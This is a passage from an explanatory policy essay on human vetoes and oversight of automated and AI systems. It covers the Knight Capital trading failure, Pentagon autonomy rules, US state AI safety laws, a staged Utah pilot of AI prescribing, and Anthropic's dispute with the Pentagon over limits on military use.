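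The directive would not have helped PocketOS, because only individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally. It also lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. These schemes would help people harmed by a firm that cannot pay damages, but would not make such a firm more careful.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction moved this date forward by a day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law and that five countries had made no visible progress. Germany's version takes effect on 9 December and covers apps, software and AI systems, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*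 (2026). Where a country is late, victims may have to rely on its older rules for a while.

### Brokers must block bad orders

American financial law has one of the clearest requirements for an automatic veto. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in 2010, partly to stop brokers from letting customers send orders through the broker's connection to an exchange without checking them. The broker must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. With narrow exceptions, it must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

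The rule was already in force when Knight Capital nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a technician who copied new trading software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched that function on, so customers' orders activated it on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled.

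Knight received 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders into the market in 45 minutes, trading more than 397 million shares and losing over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error in the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction too.

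The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight relied on people to watch its positions on a screen. It also had no check comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had come in, which would have caught the problem almost immediately. Ten years later, Citigroup's London desk also lacked a hard limit on a basket's total value.

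The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight had a much stronger reason to be careful than the fine, since it bore the trading loss itself and needed a $400 million rescue within days, but it still hadn't installed an adequate block. Shavell argues for regulation on the grounds that some firms would escape part of the cost of an accident, but a firm can also fail to see the danger. The rule didn't prevent the accident either, because nobody outside the firm had tested its controls beforehand, and a law that requires a veto has little effect until someone checks that the veto works.

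### Weapons and "appropriate" judgement

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although it is often described that way. The Congressional Research Service has explained that a person doesn't have to control each shot. Judgement can also come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and why to use the weapon.

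Senior officials hold a firmer veto over the weapon as a whole. They must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast for people to handle individually. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in urgent cases. In use, a weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator.

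This avoids promising a last-second veto that nobody could use well, as happened with the Patriot. But it relies more on approvals given long before a battle, when officials know less about what the weapon will meet. "Appropriate" is also hard to enforce, because an investigator can't easily show that a commander used too little judgement if the directive never says how much is enough.

### State laws on AI

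California has considered requiring a veto over AI more than once. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 833, introduced the next year, would require people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and approve its actions before they take effect.

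Htin criticises such laws for requiring a human check without ensuring that the human can do it. If nobody can reliably perform the check, he argues, the legislature is in effect "mandating a breach of duty", and operators are exposed to legal liability just by taking on the role. The objection is strong where an AI makes many fast adjustments, as it might on a power grid, but weaker for rare, slow and drastic actions, such as shutting down a water treatment plant. A bill could require human approval for those drastic actions and let the AI make routine adjustments on its own within set limits.

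California did pass SB 53, which follows the after-the-fact model. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers of the most capable models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Nobody has to approve a model before its release. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the law would probably not have required a report of an intrusion like the Medicare breach, which seems to have hurt nobody. The definition leaves out many near misses, even though people can learn as much from a near miss as from an accident.

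Other states have adopted versions of this model. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors look for problems before an incident forces a company to report one, but finding a problem doesn't give them the power to stop anything.

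Htin notes that Texas's AI law protects developers from liability if they follow a recognised framework for managing risk. A company can then use records of its precautions as a defence. This encourages it to keep those records, but may also encourage it to take only the precautions the framework lists.

### From approval to spot checks in Utah

A pilot program in Utah moves from a veto to later review in planned stages. On 5 October 2026, the state began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

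The first stage has a consent default, so a harmful prescription goes out only if the physician misses the problem. From the 101st patient on, the physician may read the file after the patient has started using the cream. A physician who reviews the file the same day, before a pharmacy has filled the prescription, may still have a veto in practice. A physician who reviews it a week later can only stop a treatment that has already begun.

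The decision to end the approvals should depend on what the physician found as well as on how many patients the AI has treated. If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. An AI that made a serious error in 1% of cases would still have more than a one-in-three chance of treating 100 patients without making one.

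Whether 3% is low enough depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a check costs $20 and always catches an error. If a typical error does $500 of harm, the check is worth its cost only when more than 4% of prescriptions are wrong, so 100 clean cases are enough to drop it. If an error does $10,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and showing that the AI's error rate is below that would take about 1,500 clean cases. A schedule that is reasonable for a mild cream may therefore be reckless for a blood thinner. Some acne creams are also unsafe in pregnancy, and prescriptions for those could keep the approval step for longer.

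These figures also assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only half, 100 cases with no detected errors are consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. The pilot could measure the share of errors the physician catches by having the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, or by adding some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and intercepting them before they reach a patient.

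Moving to weekly samples requires evidence about how patients fared, as well as about their prescriptions. Acne creams take weeks to work, and some side effects appear only with use, so a popular service could reach its 500th patient before anyone knows how the first ones did. A minimum waiting time would fix this. If the 400 reviews in the second stage find no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate falls to about 0.75%, provided the AI hasn't changed in the meantime. The pilot should return to an earlier stage after a significant update to the model.

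A small random sample can miss a new problem for some time. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and the physician checks 20 a week, the physician has only an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week. Adding the most unusual cases and patients' complaints to the sample would make it more informative. The pilot also needs a rule, written beforehand, that states how many errors, and of what kind, would bring back approval of every prescription.

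### Vetoes held by institutions

Ethics boards already have a veto over research on people. For research that the US government funds or conducts, a university's managers can't approve a study that the board has rejected. Sahoo and colleagues want similar bodies to control the transfer and use of AI research that someone could turn into weapons. They cite ethics boards, nuclear inspections and export controls as precedents.

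Only some of these are vetoes. Exporters of controlled goods generally need a licence to ship them, so the licensing office holds a veto, and shipments are blocked unless it consents. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but it can't itself prevent a government from enriching uranium. Its inspections are closer to accountability, with consequences that depend on other governments.

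Sahoo and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails because a university that turns down military money loses it to a less scrupulous one. Ethics statements can make this worse by letting an institution feel it has done its duty when it has only written down the risks. Their proposed veto would apply only under predefined conditions, such as credible evidence of military integration or the surveillance of marginalised groups. A group would decide, with appeals and protection against retaliation, and people from the communities most at risk would have binding votes. Universities could start by changing their contracts, and funders by attaching conditions to grants.

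The case for the proposal includes a simple model in which responsibility spread along a chain of six actors is only about 13% enforceable, while a binding veto makes it fully enforceable. But full enforceability is an assumption rather than a result, because the model sets it to 100% whenever there is a veto. The model's measure of harm also leaves out the good that a wrongly blocked project would have done. For example, a navigation system that guides drones can also guide rescue helicopters, and a committee that is never criticised for blocking it has little reason to consider the people who need rescue.

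This is part of a broader objection that the people who hold a veto may answer to nobody. Ethics boards can be wrong too, as the one in Philadelphia was when it first rejected the trial of the prescription block. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile interests could capture a veto body. Their appeals process would let researchers challenge a refusal, but it would do less for people harmed by something the committee allowed.

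Rosenbacke and colleagues include accountability for failing to stop something in their definition of control. They observe that outsiders can question, warn or publish about most AI laboratories today but can't stop them. They propose to change this gradually. A laboratory would first publish who inside it can say no, then sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop it. The law would make this compulsory only later. A contract is quicker to arrange than a law, but the laboratory can decline to renew it, so the supervisor's independence would be weakest while the arrangement was new.

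### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to control how its customers use a product. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude it from defence work.

In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, so using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law doesn't yet account for this. He accepted that military decisions belong to the government and said the company was asking for only two narrow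 exceptions.

The Pentagon wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose. It held that the law and its own policies already govern weapons and surveillance, and that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The government also argued that a supplier able to influence a model the military depends on is a security risk.

In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the security argument. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert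 Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

The dispute involves two kinds of power, contractual and technical. A promise in a contract can't block anything by itself. If the military broke it, Anthropic would first have to find out, which is hard when operations are secret, and could then only end the contract or sue. But a model trained to refuse certain tasks, or an update that disabled a function, could stop an operation as it happened. The government's worry about security applies mainly to this technical power. A customer could reduce that power by running a fixed copy of the model that the supplier can't change, and could still agree to limits on use. The copy would still refuse whatever it had been trained to refuse.

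Anthropic knows how its model fails, while the military knows the target, the rules of engagement and what will happen if it does nothing. The company's warning about reliability is therefore more persuasive than a claim to judge individual operations would be. The military also answers to Congress and the courts, whereas voters can't remove the head of a software company. But Directive 3000.09 couldn't give Anthropic the lasting assurance it wanted, because it allows autonomous weapons after review and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A limit set by Congress could provide that assurance, and it would bind every supplier's model, including those of companies that had asked for no limits.
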